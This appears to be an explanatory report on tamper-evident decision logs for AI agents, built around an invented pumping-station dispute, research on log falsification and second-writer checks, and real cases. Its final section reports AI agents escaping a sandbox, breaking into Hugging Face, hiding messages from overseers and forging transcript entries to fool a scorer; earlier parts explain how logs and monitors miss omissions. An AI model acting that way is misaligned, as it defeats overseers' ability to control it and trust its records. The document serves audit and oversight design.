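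A stolen key, such as one extracted from a chip, also casts doubt on older records. A checkpoint held outside the device protects the records it covers against any later theft. If the regulator received the station's checkpoint on 4 June and a thief took the key in July, the thief could not forge a record 4,182 that matched the checkpoint. The checkpoint would not protect against a theft on 2 June, because the thief could have written the records before the checkpoint existed.

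The owner might also claim a theft that never happened. If record 4,182 looked bad in July, the owner could say that the key had been stolen on 2 June and that anyone could have signed the record. The regulator should give more weight to a theft report that the owner made before the dispute began.

Policies go out of date in the same way. Suppose head office replaced version 5 of policy W-3 with version 6 on 2 June. The station couldn't have received the update, so it would still have been applying version 5 when V-12 opened. The record would be accurate and the policy digest would match, but the company would already have replaced those rules.

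The usual protection is an expiry time, which involves a trade-off. If a permission to open V-12 lasts one hour, it expires at 17:23:30 on 1 June at the latest, and the station can't legitimately open the valve for the remaining 71 hours. If it lasts 96 hours, the station can work through the outage, but it may keep using a withdrawn permission for up to four days. Emirdag's format has a field for a permission's expiry time, so the regulator can check afterwards whether the permission was still valid when it was used. That check depends on the record's time, so an owner who set an ordinary clock back could make an expired permission appear valid.

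A station that loses contact can keep some of its powers rather than all or none. After 24 hours without contact, for example, it could switch to a smaller set of rules that allow V-12 to open only above a higher pressure. Engineers would need to write and test these rules in advance. Each record should include the time when the station last confirmed its policy with head office, so that the regulator could distinguish a station that had received a new policy but not followed it from one that had never received it.

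### When the link returns

On 4 June, the station should first send a checkpoint covering all 8,640 records. The checkpoint is a few hundred bytes, so it can go out within seconds, while the records may take much longer to upload over a poor connection. The owner can still rewrite the log until the checkpoint leaves the building, but any change after that will show, even if the full records arrive days later.

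The station should send the same checkpoint to both the regulator and the supplier. Otherwise the owner could prepare two logs, one in which V-12 opened and one in which it didn't, and give each party the version that party would prefer. Zhang notes that at least two people must compare the roots they received to detect this. The station should also have a time-stamping service sign the checkpoint, so that one signature establishes the latest time at which any of the records could have been made.

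To keep the records safe for longer, the station could use a transparency service, an independent log that accepts signed statements and returns a receipt for each one. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how such services should work. The design, known as SCITT, became a proposed internet standard in June 2026, so it is further along than the drafts for decision records.

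Emirdag adapts SCITT to AI agents. The operator signs each record, and an independent "Evidence Custodian" checks it, adds it to a log from which nothing can be removed, and returns a receipt with the record's number, chain hash and time of arrival. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in what the agent does. If the operator and the custodian are the same organisation or work together, they can fabricate or suppress records without anyone who relies on the receipts detecting it. At the station, neither the owner nor the supplier would be a suitable custodian.

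Emirdag's April 2026 draft would still reject the station's records. The custodian must refuse any record that the operator's software captured more than 300 seconds before submission. Even if the station submitted everything the moment the link returned, only the last ten of the 8,640 records would be recent enough. Those ten would also fail, because each record must directly follow one that the custodian has already accepted, and the custodian would have refused record 8,630. Later records in the same chain would fail for the same reason, so the station couldn't continue the chain from 4 June.

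The station could get around this by submitting one new record containing the Merkle root of the whole outage log. The new record would be recent enough, and a 448-byte proof would connect record 4,182 to it. But the draft also requires a separate record for every important action, and opening V-12 would probably count as one, so submitting a single record would preserve the evidence without fully complying.

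The 300-second limit prevents an operator from taking a day to compose a favourable history and then submitting it as if it were fresh. If the custodian waived the limit for outages, a dishonest owner could get the extra time by unplugging a cable. It would be better to accept late records and mark them as late, with both the time recorded in each one and the time it arrived. Anyone who read record 4,182 would then see that it reached the custodian 37 hours after V-12 supposedly opened.

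## Can a valid log leave actions out?

A log can pass every cryptographic check and still leave out an action. If someone has only removed entries from the end, comparing the log with an entry count kept elsewhere will reveal the removal. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, can check its log against an entry count and latest hash stored outside the log.

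The count cannot reveal an action that the harness never recorded. At the invented pumping station, suppose the harness also opened V-12 at 05:20:10 on 3 June, at a pressure of 3,900 millibars, but did not record the command. The records on either side, from 05:20:00 and 05:20:30, are numbered 4,434 and 4,435, so the numbering has no gap. Every signature is valid, every hash matches and the total is still 8,640. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design that anchors agents' logs on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals for this reason. It protects the events it records but does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

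### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that no log of this kind can rule out a missing action. The proof starts from the lemma used in the earlier argument about approvals: if two histories leave the same records and a claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule (one that never gives a wrong verdict) must return "undecidable". The proof assumes that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its log but never records one it did not take, and that it cannot alter or forge an independent writer's records.

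Two possible histories of the station's outage leave the same log. In w₁, V-12 opened only at the logged times, and always at 4,500 millibars or more, as version 5 of policy W-3 requires. History w₂ is the same except for the unrecorded opening at 05:20:10. The claim that every opening complied with W-3 is true in w₁ but false in w₂, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

A corollary extends the result from this pair of histories to every log that the audited party writes alone. It assumes that in any history, one more violating action could have taken place without changing the independent records that the rule reads. If the claim is already false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, one more violating action that the audited party left out of the log would make it false without changing the records, so the lemma applies. A sound rule therefore never returns "supported" from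 such records, whatever the log contains.

More cryptography doesn't change this, because signatures, hash chains and checkpoints are all calculated from the entries in the log. An action that was never logged doesn't affect them. Zhao concludes that signatures, chains and independently held checkpoints of the audited party's entries cannot justify "supported". Even if the station had kept its link and sent the regulator each record immediately, the regulator's copy would still have lacked the 05:20:10 valve opening. A hardware counter has the same limitation because it counts records, not valve movements.

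The corollary fails if an unrecorded violation would show up somewhere else. For example, V-12's controller could refuse any command that arrived without a signed, numbered record, and keep a copy of each record it received. The harness could then open the valve only by leaving a record outside its own log. But Zhao gives only necessary conditions, and this arrangement would still not record someone turning the valve by hand.

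### One exception is enough to contradict

Contradicting a claim requires much less evidence than supporting it. Zhao considers a policy under which every action needs a grant. If the records show an action within the claim's scope, and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it, the verdict "contradicted" is correct in every history that fits those records. One authenticated email that no grant covers is enough, even if the firm has lost half its other records of actions.

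At the station, a log that the owner writes alone can therefore incriminate the owner but cannot clear it, even with 8,640 flawless records.

This asymmetry gives a dishonest owner a reason to omit violations from the log, because an omission can change the verdict from "contradicted" to "undecidable", which looks much better in a report. Zhao recommends that auditors report a lost log as a separate failure, and leaves open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation.

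Zhao assumes that the owner would not record an action the agent never took. That is doubtful in the dispute over V-12, where the owner might well do so, for instance to blame the model for a valve that an employee opened. The impossibility result is unaffected because it needs only omissions. But a false entry could produce a mistaken verdict of "contradicted" if the verdict rests on the log alone, so the regulator should look for an independent record of the opening before blaming the model.

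### Actions that are only half recorded

A log entry can also lack details that an investigator needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between covering an action and being able to reconstruct it. If a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the result, it covers the action, but nobody can work out what happened. One missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log contains.

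A log may omit an earlier attempt. In one of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell a routine message from a retry designed to get around the policy. Similarly, the station's harness might have sent a request to open V-12 at 4,380 millibars, been refused, and tried again after somebody adjusted the sensor's scale. Record 4,182 would then show only the successful request at 4,620.

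Nian and colleagues also point out that measuring how much of a run the log covers does not distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest logging the start and end of each phase, and describe the measurement as an open problem. These entries would expose a crash or an honest mistake, but would not stop a harness from leaving out a whole phase, since the harness writes the entries itself.

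### False records from working software

Zhao's cases are invented, but Dai and colleagues audited sixteen real agent frameworks. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check. The other three kept an append-only log, but the same software that ran the agent also wrote the log. In one of those three, the software also added a checksum.

A language model audited each framework by reading its source code and quoting a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. People rechecked some of the audit's other findings, but none of the verdicts on this property.

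Dai and colleagues made a harness, the coding assistant aider, falsify its log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a statement that every test had passed, which the model never wrote. The log's hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

They also found omissions that nobody had planned. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor its own rejection. It does the same with a call that contains an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SWE-agent left out 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, spread over 19 runs:

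- 21 were calls that the model sent together;
- 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects;
- two had no explanation.

SWE-agent had refused most of these calls, so they were only attempts, but an investigator might still need them. If the pumping station's model had issued a call to open V-12 and V-14 together, that call would be evidence about the model's judgement even though the harness refused it. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

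### Can a careful reader notice?

Dai and colleagues tested whether close reading can reveal a false record. They had the five harnesses attempt fourteen short coding tasks, then copied 115 of the resulting records and made one change to each copy, by removing an item, rewriting one or adding one that never happened. Three language models and a panel of people judged the altered copies and the originals without knowing which was which.

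| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged the largest number of altered records, but also two in five of the genuine ones. Clumsier forgeries would be easier to catch than these, because Dai and colleagues kept revising their method until a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered copy even with the original beside it.

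Neither Claude nor DeepSeek could tell a record with an omission from an honest one. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek did so for 8 of the 14 and for 11 of 14 honest ones. Both did much better with the invented sentence about the tests, which Claude flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. That sentence reported a test run for which the record had no output, whereas a missing reply leaves nothing suspicious in the record.

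With the record, the same three models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less from the final code alone. But they overestimated how much of their evidence had outside support by 18 to 55 percentage points. An AI auditor could therefore explain correctly and convincingly why V-12 opened without noticing that nearly all of its evidence came from the harness.

### A second record of the same run

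A harness has to send text to the model and act on the outside world. Dai and colleagues added a second writer to the ledger at both points, a logger outside the harness's control. It copies each request to the model and each reply, and it records each program that starts and each file that changes. In the strictest test, the harness had no permission to write to the logger's part of the ledger, and its only network route went through the logger.

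Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions:

- An omission check looks for items that are in the ledger but not in the record.
- A fabrication check looks for items that are in the record but not in the ledger. It also catches items that somebody has rewritten.

The two checks caught all 28 of aider's false records. Dai and colleagues then altered records from other runs and applied the checks to them one at a time, with no original for comparison, as an auditor would receive them.

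| Records | Omissions caught | Rewrites caught | Fabrications caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 |
| Held-out runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 |

The fabrication check can raise false alarms because a harness legitimately writes some text that never passes to or from the model, such as the output of the last command before a run ends. The check needs a list of exemptions for such text. With only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, it flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered held-out records. After they read some of those records and extended the list, it flagged one. An auditor with a new kind of log would start with only the exemptions they could name beforehand, so the check would flag about a third of honest records.

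The runs with GPT-5.5 are better evidence because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before those records existed. The fabrication check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The omission check flagged 15, all of them SWE-agent records that were in fact missing tool calls. To test whether the rules were too lenient, Dai and colleagues also compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task, and the check flagged every one.

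The researchers later added two more harnesses. The fabrication check again flagged no unaltered records, but the omission check flagged six, because one harness shortens long files in its record. The researchers also had a language model try to write false entries that would pass. It found one weakness, which they repaired.

#### What the second record missed

A harness can pass the same false data to both the model and the log. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the ledger of the model's messages also contained the false result. The logger on the other side had the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs in which it occurred. If somebody at the station fed a false pressure reading to both the model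 and the log, a copy of the model's messages would agree with the log, and only a separate measurement could contradict it.

The method also does not check the instructions that a harness writes for the model. It can miss a change to the last output of a run, because that output never goes back to the model and the ledger records only the exit code. An operator who controls the ledger can also rewrite it.

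The tests covered one operator and coding tasks of at most seven minutes. A coding agent works mostly with files and programs, and software can log those actions exactly. A valve acts on water, so two records of the station's run would match less exactly, and the result of 64 out of 66 may not apply to the station.

### Who could keep the second record?

A useful second writer has to be somewhere that the action cannot avoid, and outside the audited party's control. Few candidates meet both conditions.

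| Second writer | What it knows first-hand | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The service that the agent calls | The requests it received and what it did | Anything the agent did elsewhere |
| A gateway | Every request that passes through it | Requests by another route |
| An authorisation server | Which permissions a person granted | Whether the action took place |
| The model's provider | What the model received and replied | What the harness did with the reply |
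| An independent custodian | Which records the operator submitted, and when | Any action the operator did not submit |

Gateways are the most practical choice for office software, since a firm's mail often passes through one already. Their weakness is that the agent's operator usually runs the gateway too. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, surveyed seven other designs for agents' receipts and found that several sign them at a gateway or proxy inside the operator's infrastructure. In Zhao's model, a gateway counts as independent if another team runs it and the agent's team can't change its log. That may satisfy a manager, but a regulator who suspects the whole company would want someone outside the company to run the gateway.

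A gateway also has to record enough to identify the sender, and in Zhao's case of the fourth email it did not. Zhao proposes that the gateway record which program sent each message, and that each action have an identifier that appears in both logs. Entries can then be matched by identifier instead of by comparing times and addresses.

The model's provider offers a better check on the operator, because the operator cannot change the provider's copies of the model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses they added later, which receive streamed replies, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The pumping station runs its model locally, so no provider has copies of its calls.

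An independent custodian can detect a missing action from a gap in the numbering only if the harness numbered the action before dropping it. Emirdag maintains in the draft that such a gap is evidence of suppression even if someone has compromised the harness. But if the harness never numbers the opening at 05:20:10, the custodian receives 8,640 consecutive records and has no reason to object. Zhao's argument about completeness therefore still applies to a log that a custodian holds.

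### Receipts from the service that the agent calls

Figuera's design, called Sello, has the called service write the receipt. The agent's owner first gets an authorisation token that includes the owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer signs it, so the agent can't substitute another key. Each call then works like this:

1. The agent presents the token, and the service checks the issuer's signature.
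2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs the encrypted version with its own key.
5. It publishes the receipt in a public log built as a Merkle tree.
6. Later, the owner searches the log for a hash of the token, checks each receipt and decrypts it.

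The agent and the operator cannot forge a receipt because they have no key that could sign one. They also cannot hide a call by editing their own log, because the service's receipt is already stored elsewhere.

Sello doesn't completely solve the omission problem. Figuera describes a "suppression attack", in which an agent avoids every service that issues receipts. An owner who finds an empty log can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted somewhere else. Selected services could issue regular "heartbeat" receipts, so that a missing one would be suspicious. Figuera has not built this, and notes that the operator could block the heartbeats too.

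Receipts can also be missing from the results when the owner searches the log. If twenty receipts exist and the log's operator returns ten, all ten will pass every check. To guard against this, the owner could download the whole log and search it locally, or have services submit each receipt to several logs. A log could also sign a statement that its answer is complete, but the first version of Sello has no such feature.

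A more basic problem is that Sello depends on services choosing to issue receipts, and Figuera says that none did so in 2026 and that none had a reason to. This could change if the law required receipts, if a payment system settled only transactions that had them, or if customers paid more for services that provided them. These are suggestions without evidence, and for now an operator who wants independent receipts would probably have to negotiate with each service.

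Sello protects an owner who distrusts the operator, but the pumping station's owner and operator are the same company. If V-12's controller encrypted its receipts for the owner alone, only that company, a suspect in the dispute, could read the evidence. It could also claim to have lost the decryption key, without which no past receipt can be read. The station would need the version Figuera sketches, which also encrypts each receipt for a regulator.

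Revoking a key during an outage could also cause genuine receipts to be rejected. Sello rejects any receipt that entered the public log after its signing key was revoked, whatever time the receipt gives. This stops someone who has stolen the key from backdating receipts. The station's receipts could not reach a public log until 4 June. If the maker revoked the controller's key on 3 June, the owner's software would reject every receipt from the outage, including genuine ones from 1 June.

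### The valve's controller and the flow meter

Without a network, the second writers have to be at the station. V-12's own controller is the obvious candidate, since every electronic command must reach it. Suppose it has a position sensor, a memory and a signing key that the harness can't use. A flow meter in the pipe could be another, because it detects the water flowing no matter who opened the valve.

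The two devices would produce different evidence in each of these cases:

| What happened | Station's log | Controller's record | Flow meter's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-12 opened at 03:14:00 on the model's decision | Record 4,182 | Command and movement | Flow rises |
| V-12 jammed at 03:14:00 | Record 4,182, with outcome "opened" | Command without movement | No change |
| The harness opened V-12 at 05:20:10 and recorded nothing | No entry | Command and movement | Flow rises |
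| Somebody opened V-12 by hand | No entry | Movement without a command | Flow rises |
| The model chose "hold" at 03:14:00, but the harness opened V-12 and blamed the model | Record 4,182 | Command and movement | Flow rises |

With both devices, the regulator could detect a jammed valve, an unrecorded command and an opening by hand. But the records in the first and last rows are identical, although the model decided to open V-12 in only one of them. By Zhao's lemma, no sound rule could determine from these three records whether the model made the decision. The regulator would have to rerun the model on the stored readings, or the station would need a separate logger between the harness and the model, like the one Dai and colleagues used.

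With very little memory, the controller could count how often V-12 opened, and the regulator could compare the counts from just before and just after the outage. If the count rose by 13 and the station's log listed 12 openings, one opening would be missing from the log. The count would not show when it happened, but the flow meter might. Checking the meter's readings against the log would find the opening at 05:20:10, and checking the log's entries against the meter would find the jammed valve.

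Flow meter readings are also imperfect evidence of whether a valve opened. The flow could rise because a pump started, a pipe burst or V-11 opened on the same line. A brief opening might change the flow too little to notice, and an opening without pressure might produce no flow. The meter also doesn't measure the pressure that the policy depends on, so the regulator would need an independent pressure reading to decide whether an opening complied with W-3.

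To keep independent records, the flow meter and the controller need their own memory and clocks, and someone other than the owner should hold the controller's password. If the flow meter has no memory and sends its readings only to the station's computer, the harness still writes the only record of them. If the controller takes its time from the same computer, a false clock will shift both logs together. If the owner knows the password, it may be able to delete the record of the extra opening from the controller too. Without these safeguards, the controller is still useful against a faulty harness but not against a dishonest owner.

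Even good records may have gaps. If the controller lost power for 20 minutes on 2 June, V-12 could have opened during that time without being recorded. The regulator could rely on the flow meter for those minutes if the meter had its own power supply and nothing else could hide or imitate the effect of V-12 opening on its readings. Otherwise, the regulator could not determine whether the claim about every opening was true, but could still support a narrower claim that excluded those 20 minutes.

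### Cost, privacy and collusion

Recording each decision takes little computing time or storage. In tests on a laptop, Figuera's software took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt of 467 bytes. If the controller issued a receipt for each of the 8,640 decisions, the receipts would take up about 4 MB. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check each action before it happens and write a tamper-evident record. Dai and colleagues' logger added about 1.2 milliseconds to each model call.

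Logs can take up a lot of storage when agents handle long texts. Dai and colleagues estimate that their ledger needs to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, but in practice it held 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step and the logger kept each version. The comparison software also needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for each record format, and someone has to maintain those rules and investigate mismatches. For the pumping station, buying, sealing and visiting the extra devices would probably cost more than any of the computing.

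A second record also creates a second place from which private data can leak. A full copy of an agent's conversations with a model might include customers' letters or medical notes. Zhao proposes that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and storage time. For an email, the recipient and a hash of the attachment are enough to match two logs.

A log can reveal information even when its contents are hashed or encrypted. Sello's public log shows which service signed each receipt, and anyone with the agent's token can find all of its receipts. Emirdag warns that timestamps and sequence numbers alone can reveal when and how often an agent acts. An outsider who saw the same data for the station's valves might learn when the pumps work hardest, so a private log with a few named readers would be safer than a public one.

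The two writers could still agree on a false account. Emirdag calls collusion "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system". Figuera assumes that at least one service is honest, and suggests comparing receipts from several services, since a real transaction often involves more than one. A false receipt from one service would have no matching receipts from the others. Neither design can detect a false account if every writer colludes.

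The parties can make collusion less likely by choosing writers with opposing interests. A sister company of the owner would be a poor choice to hold the controller's records, however good its security. The model's supplier would be a better choice because it has a strong incentive to report an opening that the owner left out. The supplier might also report an opening that never happened, so the regulator should keep the flow meter under its own seal.

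## How have device records held up when something went wrong?

The pumping station example is invented, but three real cases test parts of the same theory. A camera signed pictures it had not taken, a car company failed to produce crash data its server had received, and investigators had to work from logs that the AI agents under investigation had tried to falsify.

### A camera that signed an AI-generated picture

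On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera attach a signed statement of origin to a photograph, using the standard set by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to Nikon, photographers who wanted the feature requested a digital certificate through the company's online service and loaded it onto the camera. Nikon therefore controlled the certificates, while photographers held the cameras that did the signing.

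Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that Adam Horshack, a photographer, had made his camera sign a picture from a different one. He did it like this:

1. He took a picture with a second Z6III that had no certificate.
2. He moved the memory card to the camera that had one.
3. He chose the Multiple Exposure mode, which combines two shots, and selected the picture on the card as the first shot.
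4. He took the second shot with the lens cap on, so it was black.
5. The camera signed the combined image, which then passed a public verification tool.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported that Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. Horshack then had an AI model generate a picture of a pug flying a passenger jet, converted it to Nikon's raw file format and got his camera to sign that too. His first picture was a photograph of a screen, but the pug was an exact digital copy of a file that no camera had captured, according to his account in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*.

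Nobody had changed the pug picture since the camera signed it, and the signature came from that camera's key, so two of the four claims were true. The claim about where the picture came from was false. The fourth claim, completeness, was not at issue because nobody expects a photographer to sign or publish every picture.

Horshack found a way to get an outside file into a process that ended in a signature, without stealing a key or breaking any cryptography. The invented station could have the same weakness if its harness had a test function that replayed saved pressure readings. A technician could replay a reading of 4,620 millibars, and the harness would sign the resulting decision as if the reading were live. The harness should either refuse to sign replayed data or mark it as replayed in a field that the signature covers. A similar rule in the camera, requiring every source frame to have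 its own valid signature, would probably have stopped both of Horshack's tests.

#### Withdrawing the certificates

Later in September, Nikon told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. The company wrote that credentials on the affected images were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Genuine photographs signed in that period lost their proof along with Horshack's pug picture, presumably because Nikon could not tell from the signatures which pictures were real.

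Suspending the service did not stop cameras from signing pictures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that a camera with a certificate could keep signing new pictures until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which would remove the certificate. The station would also keep using a revoked key during its outage, but the length of that outage depends on the network, whereas a camera's owner can choose to stay offline.

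The revocation's effect also depended on the software people used to verify pictures. By default, the available tools did not check whether a certificate had been revoked, so Horshack's pictures continued to pass. When he made the tools check, the pictures failed as they should. He asked the maintainers of one tool to make that check the default, and said he thought Nikon had done everything it could.

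### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla.

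After a fatal crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packed camera video and other data into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sent it to the company. Tesla's server confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post report, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla’s Data Hoard* describes the same routine and reports that the Autopilot computer has 32 GB of storage, so limited space is an ordinary reason to delete old files.

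Records at the station cannot leave the building for three days, whereas the car's data left within minutes. From then on Tesla, which had built Autopilot, held the only copy that anyone could easily open. That created a different risk, because the injured man, the family and the police all had to ask the company for the evidence.

#### A search that found nothing

The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives Tesla's account of its search. Tesla's system normally indexes each incoming snapshot under the identity number of the car's Autopilot computer, then unpacks it, spreads the files across its servers and lists them under a second number for the trip. Tesla found the forward-facing video and some diagnostic logs, but found neither number. It concluded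 that the car had never sent the snapshot and told the plaintiffs so.

This conclusion was wrong. According to the court's order, Tesla had the snapshot on its servers all along, and Tesla admitted this. An empty search result can mean that a record never existed or that its index entry is missing. The snapshot's index entry was missing, but Tesla treated the snapshot as if it had never existed.

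The evidence came from the car's computers, which the Florida Highway Patrol had kept and the plaintiffs obtained in August 2024. A hacker known as greentheonly examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's storage and within minutes found data that the car had marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) adds details from the trial transcript. The recovered data included the snapshot's file name, its location on Tesla's server and its hash, made with an older function called SHA-1. The plaintiffs could use these to request the specific file and check that it matched the one the car had sent. According to Tesla's access logs, the server stored the snapshot at 18:16 Pacific time (21:16 in Florida), two minutes after the crash. Electrek is openly hostile to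 Tesla, and it dates the company's admission to May 2025, although the court order of 14 April already records it. The details about the file are more reliable because they come from sworn testimony.

Tesla's server had produced the confirmation and the car had stored it outside Tesla's reach, so it worked like a receipt from a second writer. The station should likewise get a signed acknowledgement on 4 June from everyone who receives its checkpoint. If the regulator said in July that no checkpoint had arrived, the owner could then produce the acknowledgement the regulator had signed.

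#### Copy first, then switch on

The plaintiffs nearly lost this evidence. Tesla had suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained, but greentheonly strongly objected. Starting the computer sets off automatic processes, sometimes including software updates, that might have overwritten the deleted files. The plaintiffs' team worked from a copy of the storage instead.

The computer had already been on once since the crash. In June 2019, a police officer took it to a Tesla service centre, where a technician tried to retrieve data. The technician later swore that he had never powered it up. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding machine-generated evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

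An investigator at the station should copy the control computer's disk before restarting it. Comparing the restart counts in two TPM quotes would show whether somebody had already switched the machine off and on.

#### Tesla's explanation and the verdict

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data. Tesla said it had made a reasonable mistake or, at worst, been negligent. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told the Washington Post that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper, and he told the jury that it had no reason to hide data that showed McGee had time to react. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, an engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered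 it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it.

Once both sides had the snapshot, they argued about its meaning more than its accuracy. A video made from the data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and then a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla took the video as proof that an attentive driver could have stopped in time, while the plaintiffs took it as proof that the car had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. The data was genuine and compatible with both readings. Even if record 4,182 were perfect, the station's owner and the model's supplier could still disagree in much the same way about what it meant.

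In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and liable for $243 million. Tesla's motion to overturn the verdict called the dispute over the data an "irrelevant issue", although a person familiar with the company's thinking told the Washington Post that the dispute had probably affected the result. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and on 9 July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting the company.

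The issue was whether the record was complete. The car had recorded the data, but Tesla did not hand all of it over. Signing the snapshot would not have helped while nobody outside Tesla could get the file. The plaintiffs were also lucky that the police had kept the computers and that the deleted data were still readable. Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and greentheonly says he could not recover such a file from a car that crashed today.

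### The logs behind the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators learned in six days on OpenAI's premises and discusses the weaknesses of their evidence at length.

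They worked mainly from two records:

| Record | Who wrote it | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | The agents, who hid messages to one another in a service for installing software | 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Transcripts | OpenAI's systems, as the agents ran | About 1,300 runs, with each agent's reasoning, commands and results |

OpenAI held both. The investigators could not take data from its systems themselves, but they could ask for more, and OpenAI supplied it several times. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. It assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign that this was untrue, but they could not confirm it independently.

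#### Testing for missing entries

The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. A search like that can miss agents that took part in other ways. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts that contained the message board's address.

The investigators then tested this larger set for completeness. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor would check the station's log against the flow meter in the same way.

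Much of the missing activity seems to have vanished when the agents' working environments reset, which wiped their recent history. Other transcripts stopped early for unknown reasons. The test also missed any activity that left no message on the board, and some agents had exchanged files through outside services. Wijk and colleagues think these channels carried only a small share of the communication.

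#### Commands that never ran

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. In one, an agent appears to run a command that prints the word "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". The agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carries out commands, so the transcript listed a different command from the one the computer ran.

In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, the harness falsified its own log. Here the agents interfered with the machinery beneath the harness, so even a correctly working harness would have written a false entry, and a signature on that entry would have been valid. If someone tampered with the station's link to the valves in the same way, the harness could send and record "open V-11" while V-12 opened instead.

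The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks as intended. The false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents could not set up the falsification without leaving traces in the transcript. Many agents also wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. But the investigators could not rule out subtler falsification, and their search had missed some known cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board.

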